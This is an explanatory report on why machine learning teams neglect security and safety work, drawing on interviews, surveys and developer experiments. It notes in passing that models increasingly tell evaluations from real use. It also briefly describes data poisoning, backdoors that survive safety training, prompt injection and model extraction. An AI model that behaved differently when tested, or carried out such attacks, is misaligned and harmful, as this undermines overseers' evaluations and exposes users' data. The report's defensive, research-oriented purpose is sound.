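# Why machine learning teams neglect security and safety risks, and what organizational fixes work

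## What security and safety work does a machine learning team have to do?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, called a model, learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use models to predict who will repay a loan. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, use the same basic approach to make chatbots and AI agents. Agents use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with little human supervision. A machine learning team consists of the researchers, data scientists and engineers who train, test, adapt or deploy models. They spend most of their effort making models work well. But a model that works well can still leak the data it learned from, follow a stranger's instructions or give dangerous advice. Preventing these failures takes separate work, which many teams skip.

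### Security risk and safety risk

Security risk is the chance that someone, or an AI agent, gains access to a system or manipulates it without permission. Safety risk is the chance that a model causes harm through its own behaviour or through misuse. A self-driving car may drive well in ordinary traffic but still let a hacker in over the network. Biases that a medical model learned may harm patients even if the model is well protected against unauthorized access.

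Both examples come from *AI Safety vs. AI Security* by Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), who propose separating the two by intent, so that accidents are safety problems and attacks are security problems. Not everyone uses the words that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, includes criminal use of AI among its safety concerns.

Accidents and deliberate attacks require different protections. Lin and colleagues compare the problem to sending a message down a noisy line. A checksum, a short number that the sender computes from the message, will catch accidental garbling but not an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a team learns rather little about attacks by testing its model thoroughly for accidents.

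Each risk can also lead to the other. Someone who hijacks a car's software can crash it, turning a security failure into a safety failure. A flaw in a model's behaviour, such as accepting input too readily, can let an attacker get at private data. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) therefore treats threat modelling, the security practice of working out who might attack and how, as one input to a wider safety assessment. It also warns that using terms loosely can give false assurance. A manager who hears that a model passed its safety tests may assume it was tested against attackers, when the tests only covered the harm its answers could do.

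### One model, from data to release

Take a language model that a frontier lab trains and that a bank later builds into an assistant for its customers.

The lab starts by **collecting data**, much of it from the web. Some of that text contains private details or dangerous knowledge, so the team filters it. An attacker may also have poisoned the data, which means tampering with it to change what the model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of training datasets that are published as a list of web addresses rather than the pages themselves, as they often are. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and put up new content. Publishers can counter this by releasing a cryptographic hash of the data, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the content changes.

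Finding poisoned examples in a huge collection is very hard, though, and a team may discover them only after training, if ever. For that reason, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, tells developers to document where public training data came from. The record should include at least the source and the date, so that when a site is reported as poisoned, the team can check whether it used data from that site.

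**Training** comes next. In pre-training, the model takes in billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, the team adjusts the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, and does much of the work of curbing harmful behaviour. Post-training data can also be poisoned, because the lab may gather examples and ratings from many people. The bank faces a related risk when it adapts the finished model, because a supplier's model can carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training by the customer and extra safety training.

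ETSI asks teams to use separate computing environments for development, limit each user's access there to what they need, and protect confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. NIST adds that teams should treat the model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system so that a bad output can do little damage.

The next task is **testing**. Ordinary tests measure accuracy, and careful teams also try odd inputs. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), one data scientist describes challenging teammates: "I'll give you a treat if you can break the model." This works well for finding a crash on negative numbers but poorly for finding an evasion attack, in which someone makes small, calculated changes to an input so that the model misreads it. The textbook example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system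 mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

Teams look for attacks through red teaming, in which people or other models try to make the system misbehave before outsiders do. For models that can take actions, teams also use sandboxed evaluation, which means running the model in a closed-off computing environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. Neither method is conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. The bank also has to do its own testing. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, rather than rely on the supplier's results.

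**Internal use** usually comes before release and is easy to overlook. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Labs give such models privileged jobs, such as machine learning engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). A model that misbehaves at this stage may have access to the lab's own code and the training of its successor. Useful protections include narrow permissions, logs of what the model does, and some testing before staff get access as well as before customers do.

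Companies face little outside pressure to manage the risks of using their AI systems internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, but the public cannot see internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. A year later, three regulatory frameworks required frontier developers to plan for these risks and write reports on them, but developers still had no standard procedure for telling the public.

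At **release**, the bank connects the model to account records and opens it to customers, which makes two kinds of attack possible. In prompt injection, text given to the model overrides the developer's instructions. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A customer can type the text directly, or an attacker can hide it in a document that the assistant will read. In extraction, someone uses the model's answers to recover its training data or to copy the model, for instance by sending it many thousands of questions and training another model on the replies.

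Limits on the number of queries slow this down. Input and output filters, logs and an incident plan help with the rest. Teams also need to repeat security tests after a major update. Developers layer these safeguards because each one fails sometimes. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got through about half the time. Many labs also publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's abilities, test results, known risks and safeguards.

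### Who does which part

Job titles vary, and in a small company one person may hold several of these roles.

| Role | Main job | Protective work that usually goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Develops new models and training methods | Studies how models fail and how to prevent it |
| Data scientist | Prepares data, builds and evaluates models | Checks data quality, tests for errors and bias |
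| Machine learning engineer | Builds the systems that move data and run models | Controls access, keeps logs, limits queries |
| Product manager | Decides what to build and by when | Makes room for checks in the schedule |
| Security team | Protects networks, accounts and software | Tests the infrastructure, responds to break-ins |
| Responsible AI staff | Work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety | Write guidelines, review products, run fairness tests |

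In this table, defending the model itself against attacks is nobody's main job. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, and only one described a dedicated team for such attacks. The others tended to see the job as someone else's. One said it belonged to the security programmer, another to the web developers, and a third thought the owner of the company would answer for a breach. The security team might never have met the people who built the model. A manager at a bank said of the two groups that "we live in two different sets of worlds".

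There are also gaps in knowledge within the machine learning team. Several data scientists did not know how their data had reached them, and a data engineer did not know what the models would do with it. Attackers who poison data exploit these gaps, since the person who brings in the bad data is often separate from the person whose model it damages.

Responsible AI staff have trouble communicating across professions. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that engineers often lack training in explaining test results to colleagues in design, business or compliance. Staff from law, ethics or design struggle to turn a principle into something an engineer can build. The problem is worse between companies. The lab in the example cannot see how the bank's customers use the assistant, and the bank cannot see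 the choices the lab made in training.

Teams could share some of this knowledge through written records, but they mostly don't. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) found that the usual templates for documenting models and datasets leave out security. People also fill in the templates inconsistently. In one 2022 study that Appel cites, fewer than half of the models had a model card (a short standard description of the model), and fewer than a fifth of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations.

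Formal standards help only partly. The ETSI standard assigns each duty to a "developer", a "system operator" or a "data custodian", but a company that trains and runs its own model is both developer and operator, and still has to decide which employee will do the work. The standard is also not designed for academics whose systems will never be used outside the laboratory. That seems reasonable, but if a prototype later becomes a product, it may have no record of its data.

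### Three kinds of neglect

A protection may be missing because the team did not know about the risk, knew and decided not to act, or meant to act but never did. These cases look the same from outside but need very different remedies. Training can help people who did not know about the risk, but it does nothing for those who know and have a reason to refuse, and little for those who already agree but have no time.

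The interviews by Mink and colleagues include examples of all three. A data scientist who worked on summarising clients' contracts had heard of risks to data but not to models: "this is the first time I'm hearing about these things". An analyst argued that a bank cares too much about accuracy to give any up, so the security staff should adapt rather than the modellers. This is a defensible decision, since some defences do make a model less accurate, and refusing one can be right where an attack is unlikely or would do little harm. An engineer accepted that defences mattered, but had projects "squeezed into very short time intervals" and no energy left over.

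Some cases fit more than one of these categories. One company let clients query its models through an interface, which was all the access an attacker needed. An engineer there knew that attackers can craft misleading inputs but was not worried, thinking they would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems. The engineer had made a decision, but out of ignorance about how much access an attack required. Lack of time is also ambiguous, because an engineer who never gets to the defence has failed to follow through, while whoever set the deadline may have chosen to leave it out.

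### What each kind of study can show

Researchers have mostly studied these questions by asking people. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined these methods. In three studies, researchers observed and questioned people at work, and in two they ran controlled experiments.

Interviews are good for uncovering reasons, including ones the researcher had not thought of. By asking follow-up questions, Mink and colleagues discovered that some people who said they knew about attacks on models were thinking of a different technique with a similar name. The team left security out of its recruitment advertisement to avoid attracting only people who cared about it. Even so, people misremember, and they like to look responsible. Twenty-one interviews can show that an obstacle exists but cannot show how common it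 is, and the researchers did not claim that they could.

Surveys can estimate how common something is if the right people answer. Comparing them over time is risky. A 2024 survey found more practitioners who considered fairness an important concern than a 2019 study had, but the two used different samples, which may explain some of the rise. Surveys also rely on self-reporting, and a respondent who says security is important may not have run a security test all year.

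**Observation** shows what people do more directly than interviews, including checks that everyone meant to run but nobody did, which an interviewee may forget to mention. It is slow, companies are reluctant to allow it, and it usually covers one or a few workplaces. If a team improves while a researcher is watching, several things may have changed at once, including the researcher's presence.

**Controlled experiments** deal with that problem by making a change for some people and not others, ideally at random, and comparing the results. They are the best way to find out whether a particular fix causes a difference. Their weakness is a lack of realism, since a developer who heeds a warning during a two-hour exercise may ignore it months later when a launch is due.

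Every method also depends on who agrees to take part. Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing site and spoke mainly to people who forecast sales, classified images or did similar work. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies up to August 2025, most of which concern similar predictive models. It is unclear whether the findings hold for teams that build large generative models, and Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study the frontier labs.

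## Do machine learning teams neglect security because they do not know the risks?

When companies leave their models open to attack, researchers most often blame a lack of knowledge. This explanation is attractive because it suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell people about the risk so that they deal with it. There is fairly good evidence that most practitioners know little about attacks on models, as the explanation predicts, but much weaker evidence that the well-informed ones defend theirs.

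Most of this research is about attacks on the model itself, usually called adversarial machine learning. It therefore applies to security risk, and only indirectly to the harm a model might do without an attacker.

### What practitioners knew

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an early Microsoft study of this question, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organizations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, which does not match its results.) One security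 analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Security staff had gaps in their knowledge too. Many assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch could already withstand these attacks, perhaps because they thought the large companies that published them had tested them. Some organizations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle the problem. The organizations studied were mostly large and in security-sensitive industries, so a more typical group might have known even less.

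Later in 2020, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues ran an online survey for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). Ninety-four people completed it, and the researchers analysed the 83 responses left after removing students. The survey briefly explained each of four attacks so that respondents could recognise one even if they didn't know its name. Still, 24% had never heard of any of them.

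That also means three quarters had heard of at least one. But the respondents were probably better informed than most, because they had volunteered, unpaid, for a survey they were told was about security and privacy.

Boenisch and colleagues also combined 13 questions about attacks and defences into an awareness score. Scores correlated moderately with years of machine learning experience (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but did not differ reliably by academic degree or company size. About 65% of respondents called securing models important or very important, but this opinion was almost unrelated to their awareness scores (a correlation of 0.07). Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, while others may have sincerely believed that security matters but never looked into it.

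People who have heard of an attack may still misunderstand it. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Many confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One person started on misleading inputs and ended up talking about access keys. Another thought an attacker would have to log in to the company's computers to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, although the model's answers to ordinary queries can be enough. A third associated the word "backdoor" with malicious Python packages.

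Someone who thinks every attack begins with a break-in will lock down the servers and consider the model safe. Nine of the 15 believed they already had some defence in place. Some had useful measures that they didn't think of as security. For example, they had people check the data, or they retrained the model on cases it was unsure about, which improves the model and makes some attacks harder.

Many of the start-up staff described whole workflows, sometimes with several models feeding into one another. Academics tend to miss this wider context, and most research papers attack a single model in isolation. A course based on those papers could be accurate and still leave an engineer unsure how to apply it at work.

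### Why people do not learn about attacks

Mink and colleagues give the most detailed account of the obstacles, based on 21 interviews that cover every stage from hearing about an attack to installing a defence. They advertised the interviews on the freelancing platform Upwork, offering $89 for 90 minutes. Applicants needed at least a year's experience of gathering data or building predictive models in a company. The researchers asked about people's education, projects and general security practices before asking about attacks on models, to see whether anyone would mention them unprompted. Nearly half of the participants did not know about such attacks, and only one had ever implemented a defence.

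The first barrier is that practitioners mostly learn what a project, client or degree requires, which rarely includes attacks on models. They learn this way because machine learning produces far more new material than anyone can follow, and one research scientist said it was a coincidence what you come across. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. One engineer had taken privacy certifications to reassure big clients, but Mink and colleagues knew of no certification in defending models that a client could ask for.

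Universities had done only a little better. Three participants had studied the subject in master's-level courses. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a concrete defence. Podcasts and blogs reached more people, but they also covered attacks much more than defences. The details were in research papers, which one participant estimated perhaps one practitioner in ten could read.

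Participants relied on colleagues for advice about what to read and how to build things, but only one worked with specialists in machine learning security. Another said their company held lunchtime talks to spread unfamiliar ideas between teams but had never held one about security.

The participant with specialist colleagues worked on military data and saw attacks "all the time". Even so, clients often did not ask for defences, and the team had to persuade its data suppliers that the danger was real. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that people learn more about security risks when they work against a known enemy than when they do ordinary commercial work.

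### Judging the risk to one's own model

Someone who knows that attacks exist still has to work out whether they threaten a particular system. Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model against attacks before release, and none monitored a running model for attacks.

The teams evaluated their models mostly for accuracy, but a very accurate model can still fail on an input that an attacker has chosen. For monitoring, one team compared its current data with last month's, and others waited for clients to report errors. These methods might reveal an attack that badly damaged performance, but only after the damage, and they would probably miss a single well-made misleading input.

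Misunderstandings made the problem worse. A manager at a bank that let clients query its models was not very concerned about attacks because the security team would be the "first line of defense". But a client who is allowed to query a model does not have to get past the security team to extract private data from it.

Some of these misunderstandings arose towards the end of the interviews, after the researchers gave participants a definition and several examples of attacks. Some participants then formed wrong ideas about what an attacker would need or which defences would work, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. A short awareness course without such a discussion could leave people confident in mistaken ideas.

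### What stops people who do know

Putting a defence in place takes other people's help as well as knowledge of the risk. A data scientist who learns about poisoned data and wants to protect a model needs time from her manager, information from the people who collected the data, and perhaps permission to accept a small loss of accuracy. She can expect an answer to these requests if protecting the model is part of her job, but if it is nobody's job, she is asking for favours, and nobody will notice if she gives up.

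Mink and colleagues found that people responded differently when no one was assigned responsibility for these risks. Some acted on conscience, like the engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others followed company rules, which did not mention attacks on models. It is hard to blame them, since most employees work this way, but a company that makes no one responsible for these risks relies on employees to address them voluntarily.

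In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, most respondents said that somebody looked after the security of their models, but some at firms of every size said that nobody did. Some respondents trusted their cloud provider, and one hoped that the provider's default protections were enough. Among the start-up staff whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed, four of 15 placed the responsibility elsewhere, such as with the client or other teams.

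Separation between teams can also leave people who understand data poisoning without the information they need to stop it. The best chance to catch poisoned data is during collection or training, but the effects may appear only after launch, when a third group sees them. Several people Mink and colleagues interviewed treated their data as safe because it was internal, without knowing whether anyone had protected it.

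A company's employees may together know everything needed to defend a model and still be unable to defend it. This is in a sense a lack of knowledge, but training each of them would not fix it. They need to talk to each other, and someone has to be responsible for making sure they do.

Participants also thought they lacked tools. Several free toolkits for testing and defending models existed by then, but nobody in the study knew of one. Many said they would use a defence if it came with the software libraries or cloud services they already had. Some also cited deadlines, the loss of accuracy and the price of experts, which one person put at millions of dollars a year for a small team.

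These last answers may be unreliable because they are largely predictions of what would get in the way. Only one participant had ever implemented a defence, and many had only just heard of the attacks. An engineer who blames a lack of tools might, given the tools, find that the real obstacle is the deadline.

### Were attacks too rare to worry about?

Practitioners may instead have paid little attention to attacks on models because such attacks were rare. Seven of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. One, who worked on medical AI, could not see what anybody would gain by fooling the model.

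The best early figures support them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), and 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had got round their AI systems. Asked for details, only five described an attack on a model. Three of these involved misleading inputs, but two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents doubted were deliberate. The other two involved poisoning. In one, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The rest of the replies described data breaches, stolen computing power and other ordinary security problems, or were too vague to classify. So only three to five respondents, or 2% to 4% of the sample, described what looks like an attack on a model.

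Mink and colleagues still think the danger was real. They point out that attackers had poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and had fooled the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. Researchers had also broken into or misled many commercial models to show that it could be done. Mink and colleagues argue that the known cases may understate the true number because such attacks are hard to detect. Their interviews support this, since none of the participants was watching for attacks and their teams could have been attacked without knowing it.

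The count also depends on what one includes. A cybersecurity specialist told Bieringer and colleagues about "plenty of cases" in which common criminals had deliberately exploited gaps in an AI system or the processes around it. They had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. A researcher looking for the sophisticated techniques in academic papers might leave these cases out, even though they harmed the companies involved.

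Differences in who can access a model explain part of the disagreement. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). About a third let outsiders send queries to their models and see the results. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs, and another quarter skipped at least one of these questions. Many published attacks also assumed conditions that were uncommon in practice. For example, most methods for copying a model needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, while companies that allowed queries tended to permit either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. The researchers suggest that these limits may help explain why earlier surveys had found so few incidents.

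For some teams, then, ignoring certain attacks was sensible. A company that forecasts sales from its own records has little to fear from outsiders sending misleading inputs. But attackers who cannot send inputs to a model may still be able to tamper with its training data or with the model it was adapted from. Among respondents who kept their training data private, about four in ten had taken at least some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it first. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that someone else had trained.

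A team can know that it is safe only by working through these questions, and some respondents to the 2022 survey clearly had. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not access the data. One explained that the data came from clinical studies the organization ran itself, which is a good reason. Others seemed to be guessing. In five replies, respondents dismissed misleading inputs by pointing to the training data, which such an attack does not touch. Grosse and colleagues could not check which dismissals were correct.

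The argument that attacks are rare is weaker for applications built on language models. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, and an assistant that reads emails or web pages also takes in text from people who never log in, so teams cannot claim that nobody can reach their model. The tests summarised by the *International AI Safety Report* show how easily skilled attackers can succeed, but not how often such attacks happen. The 2023 access survey is little help with these systems because Grosse and colleagues did not send it to people who worked only with ready-made products such as ChatGPT.

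### Do people who know more do more?

The strongest evidence for the knowledge explanation also comes from the 2022 survey. The 40 respondents who said they knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about every real attack on the list, and reported more protective measures, than the other 99. The difference in measures was statistically significant (p = 0.0024). To check whether respondents were thinking about their answers, Grosse and colleagues included a nonsensical, invented attack. Some rated it as highly relevant, but respondents overall took it less seriously than the real attacks.

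This result has several limitations. Respondents judged their own knowledge, and the list of measures included general ones such as documentation and incident response plans. The number of measures also rose with past incidents, expected risk and the company's experience of running models. An incident may lead a company both to educate its staff and to improve its defences, without the education causing the improvement. Grosse and colleagues similarly note that knowing more may make people worry more, but worry may also lead them to learn more.

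Greater knowledge of AI security did not always go with better protection. In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues found no correlation between respondents' knowledge and how much access outsiders had to their data or models. They suggest that access may depend on other factors, such as the business model. This seems likely, because a company that sells predictions has to let customers query its model, however well its engineers understand the risk.

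The newest study is too small to settle the question. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning showed no such link. But ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with, so the survey can't establish that this experience makes no difference. The survey also measured concern, which doesn't always lead to action.

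The second half of the study tested hacking puzzles as a way of teaching. Fifteen students, most specialising in information security, tried two puzzles. In the harder one, they had to feed false data to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook a popular cookie for something else. Afterwards, more of them disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. A practical exercise can apparently change how people see the subject, at least among enthusiasts and immediately afterwards. The study had no comparison group and did not track the students into jobs. The professionals and the students also answered different questions, so despite its title the study offers little direct comparison between industry and academia.

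None of these studies followed developers of language model applications as they dealt with prompt injection. These developers may well have heard more about attacks than the data scientists of 2020 had. But surveys of people who work on forecasting and image classification cannot show whether language model developers understand attacks better or have anyone assigned to stop them.

Boenisch and colleagues describe experimental work in which Naiakshina and colleagues gave computer science students ordinary programming tasks. The students used significantly more security measures only when the instructions explicitly asked for them, and those who knew about secure methods did not always write secure code. These were students completing an exercise, not professionals with a product to launch, but the result fits what practitioners told Mink and colleagues about learning and doing what somebody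 requires.

Ignorance is therefore a real cause of neglect, and probably the main one for people who have never heard of these attacks. Some others neglect security because they misunderstand the risks, such as those who trust a firewall to protect a model that customers can query. But slightly more than half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had heard of attacks on models, and only one person had implemented a defence, so something other than a lack of awareness was holding most of them back. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in their 2020 interviews, where all 28 organizations considered the security of AI important but only six were ready to assign staff to it.

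Ignorance probably explains even less of the neglect at a frontier lab, which employs people who study how models fail. The other obstacles could easily persist there, because a lab full of experts can still leave a task without an owner or separate the people who understand an attack from those who could prevent it. These interviews and surveys can't show how often that happens.

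## When does ignoring a risk pay, and can rewards change that?

A team can understand an attack, know how to stop it, and still be worse off for stopping it. To see why, compare what a protection costs the team with what the team itself would lose without it. On this account, a team has a reason to adopt a protection when:

*its share of the loss × the fall in probability × the size of the loss > the cost to the team*

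Suppose a bank's machine learning team could spend $50,000 on limiting and logging customers' queries to a model. This would cut the chance of a leak that would cost the bank $10 million by two percentage points, which saves the bank $200,000 on average, four times the cost. But the team might bear only a tenth of the loss, through a smaller budget and lost bonuses. Its own gain is then $20,000 on average, so if the $50,000 comes out of its budget, it ends up $30,000 worse off.

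This team would need to bear a quarter of the loss before the measure paid for itself. The bank could also change the decision without increasing the penalty for a leak. If a central fund paid $40,000 of the cost, the team would spend $10,000 to gain $20,000. Or the bank could reward the team for installing the limits, whether or not anyone attacks.

Ignorance affects the same calculation. An engineer who has never heard of extraction attacks assumes that a measure against them would not lower the probability of a loss. A course might correct that estimate to two percentage points, but a team that bears a tenth of the loss would still serve its own interests by skipping the measure. Training can therefore give people an accurate view of the risk without changing what they do about it.

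In practice, nobody knows that the measure reduces the risk by two points. Companies have few confirmed attacks on models to count, so the estimate is largely a guess, and a team with a launch coming up has a motive to guess low. Experience does little to correct the guess, because a two-point reduction changes the outcome in only one case out of 50. A manager who judges teams by visible results will usually see that one team spent $50,000, another didn't, and neither had a leak.

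Sometimes skipping a protection is the right decision for everyone. If the limits cost $250,000, the bank would lose money by installing them, so an engineer who refused would be acting in the bank's interest.

### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision. The bank's team imposes one on the rest of the bank, and the bank may impose another on its customers. Suppose that $8 million of the $10 million loss would fall on customers whose records leaked. The bank's own expected saving drops to $40,000, so even its chief executive has a financial reason to refuse the $50,000 measure, although the bank and its customers together would gain $150,000 from it. A bonus scheme won't fix this unless the bank has a reason to care about its customers' losses, such as a law, a contract or the fear of losing their business.

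Security advice can create externalities too. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ordinary computer users behave rationally when they ignore it, because following it takes effort that is usually worth more than the direct losses it would prevent. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, estimated that if users spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. Every user would have to spend the minute, while only a few would ever have fallen victim. A minute a day is about six hours a year, which is too long for someone to spend avoiding an average phishing loss of a dollar a year.

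The experts who write such advice don't spend those hours, so they have little reason to keep it short. The same is true of a company's security team when it adds a mandatory check to every project.

Herley's argument applies less well to developers. An ordinary user who takes a precaution protects one account, while a developer who spends three hours on the same problem may protect a million. That benefit far outweighs the work, but it goes to the users, so ignoring the advice may still be rational for the developer, although it is much more likely to be bad for everyone else.

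Workplaces often strengthen the incentive to ignore risks. A deadline makes a protection harder to justify, because a week of an engineer's time is worth more just before a launch than just after it. Promotion rules can leave employees with almost nothing to gain from adding protections. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) quotes a product manager who said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". A manager who expects to change jobs within two years also has little to fear from a leak that will probably happen after they leave.

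Competition between frontier labs could have similar effects. A lab that delays a model for a month of extra testing bears the whole cost of the delay, perhaps by losing customers to a rival. If the testing prevents harm to the public, most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the lab. The lab may also expect a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway, so its own caution would hardly reduce the chance of harm. But a lab has a stronger commercial reason to guard its model weights than to stop customers misusing the model, because it loses an expensive asset if someone steals the weights.

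### What happens when someone asks for security

A series of experiments on password storage comes close to testing this account. A developer who stores passwords badly loses almost nothing personally, and good methods are widely available. A website should never store passwords in readable form. It should add a random value, called a salt, to each password and then store only a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. The salt makes the hashes differ even when two users have the same password.

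Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, gave 40 computer science students up to eight hours to build the registration page for a social network. They told half the students to store passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use. Half of each group used a framework with optional built-in secure storage, and the rest had to write their own. Of the 20 students who weren't asked for security, two tried to provide it, and both gave up. Of the 20 who were asked, 14 tried and 12 succeeded to some degree.

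Of the 28 students who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up with a site for sharing sports photos. They said they had just lost their developer and hired freelancers to finish the registration page. They randomly assigned 260 Java developers to one of four offers: €100 or €200, with or without a request for secure storage. Forty-three completed the job and submitted usable work. The researchers left one of them out of the statistical tests because that freelancer suspected the job was a study.

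The freelancers behaved much like the students. Thirteen of the 21 who had received the request protected the passwords in their first submission, compared with four of the 21 who had not. Several said that a client who wants security should say so in the task description. One looked for it there and asked, "can you tell me where is it written?"

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the supposed client asked for secure storage. Adding it took a median of about three hours. One freelancer called it "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes, but used an outdated method without a salt. Another wanted €20 more. Three of the 18 freelancers who got this request used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, so the passwords were still exposed even though these freelancers had done what they understood the client to want. A request can therefore get people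 to work on security even when they don't know how to do it properly.

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 80 freelancers who could use AI assistants. They hired the freelancers between February and June 2024, this time telling them that it was a study. They asked half for secure storage and, separately, told half to use an AI tool, leaving the others free to choose. The table shows how many people in each experiment at least hashed the passwords before any follow-up request.

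| Participants | With a request for security | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, before AI assistants | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, before AI assistants | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers in 2024, free to use AI | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Freelancers in 2024, told to use AI | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Asking for security made a large difference every time, and telling people to use AI did not have the same effect. Yardim and colleagues also recorded the screens of 21 students in a smaller laboratory study. One student, who had not been asked for security, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got an answer that included a good hashing method. The student copied the rest of the answer but left out the hashing, and later claimed to have been unaware of security.

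These assistants are now old. A current one might well store passwords securely without being asked, which would reduce the difference. It would then matter less whether developers cared, at least for a problem with a standard solution.

In the 2019 experiment, 11 of the 22 freelancers paid €200 protected the passwords at first, compared with six of the 20 paid €100. Chance could easily explain this difference in so small a group (p = 0.22 before correcting for multiple tests). Naiakshina and colleagues warn that they could have detected only large effects, and they recommend further study of pay.

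Pay did affect who took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 14 of 20 developers accepted €200, but only 11 of 31 accepted €100. When it didn't mention security, 12 of 18 accepted €100. Developers seem to have seen security as extra work and wanted extra money for it. This complicates the main result a little, because the developers who accepted €100 for a job that included security may have been unusually confident or keen, so the groups that did the work were not quite random.

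More importantly, the experiment did not test a reward for security. The €200 was a flat fee for a working page, which a freelancer would earn whether or not they protected the passwords. In the calculation above, doubling the fee left the developer's share of the loss unchanged, at close to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about bonuses that depend on security, but it suggests that a company shouldn't expect better security just because it pays its engineers well.

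It is less clear why asking worked. Developers who are asked for security learn that the client cares about it, and they also have reason to fear that the client will reject insecure work. The experiments changed this information and this incentive together, so they don't separate the two effects. Adding a sentence to a task description takes almost no effort, and it had a larger effect than any other change the researchers tried.

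The result also holds for professionals with permanent jobs. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) added 36 company developers. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, but a request still made a significant difference.

Machine learning teams can copy the method, but only for defences that someone can specify. A developer who is asked to store passwords securely can find the well-known answer in an afternoon. Prompt injection has no such answer, so an engineer who is asked to make an assistant resist it may add a weak filter and sincerely report the job as done, like the freelancers who used Base64. A team lead will probably get more by asking for specific measures, such as a limit on queries, a record of where the data came from, or a test against a named set of attacks.

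### What product managers say about rewards

In companies, a product manager often writes the task description. Engineers and ethics staff tend to see product managers as the people who decide whether a product can wait for a check. To get product managers' own view, Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, all in the United States and most in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in several countries who had listed product management as their field. Only 49% of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and another 24% worked in product marketing. They all used generative AI at work, but many used it for tasks such as writing or data analysis, so the results apply much more to companies that use AI than to the labs that build it.

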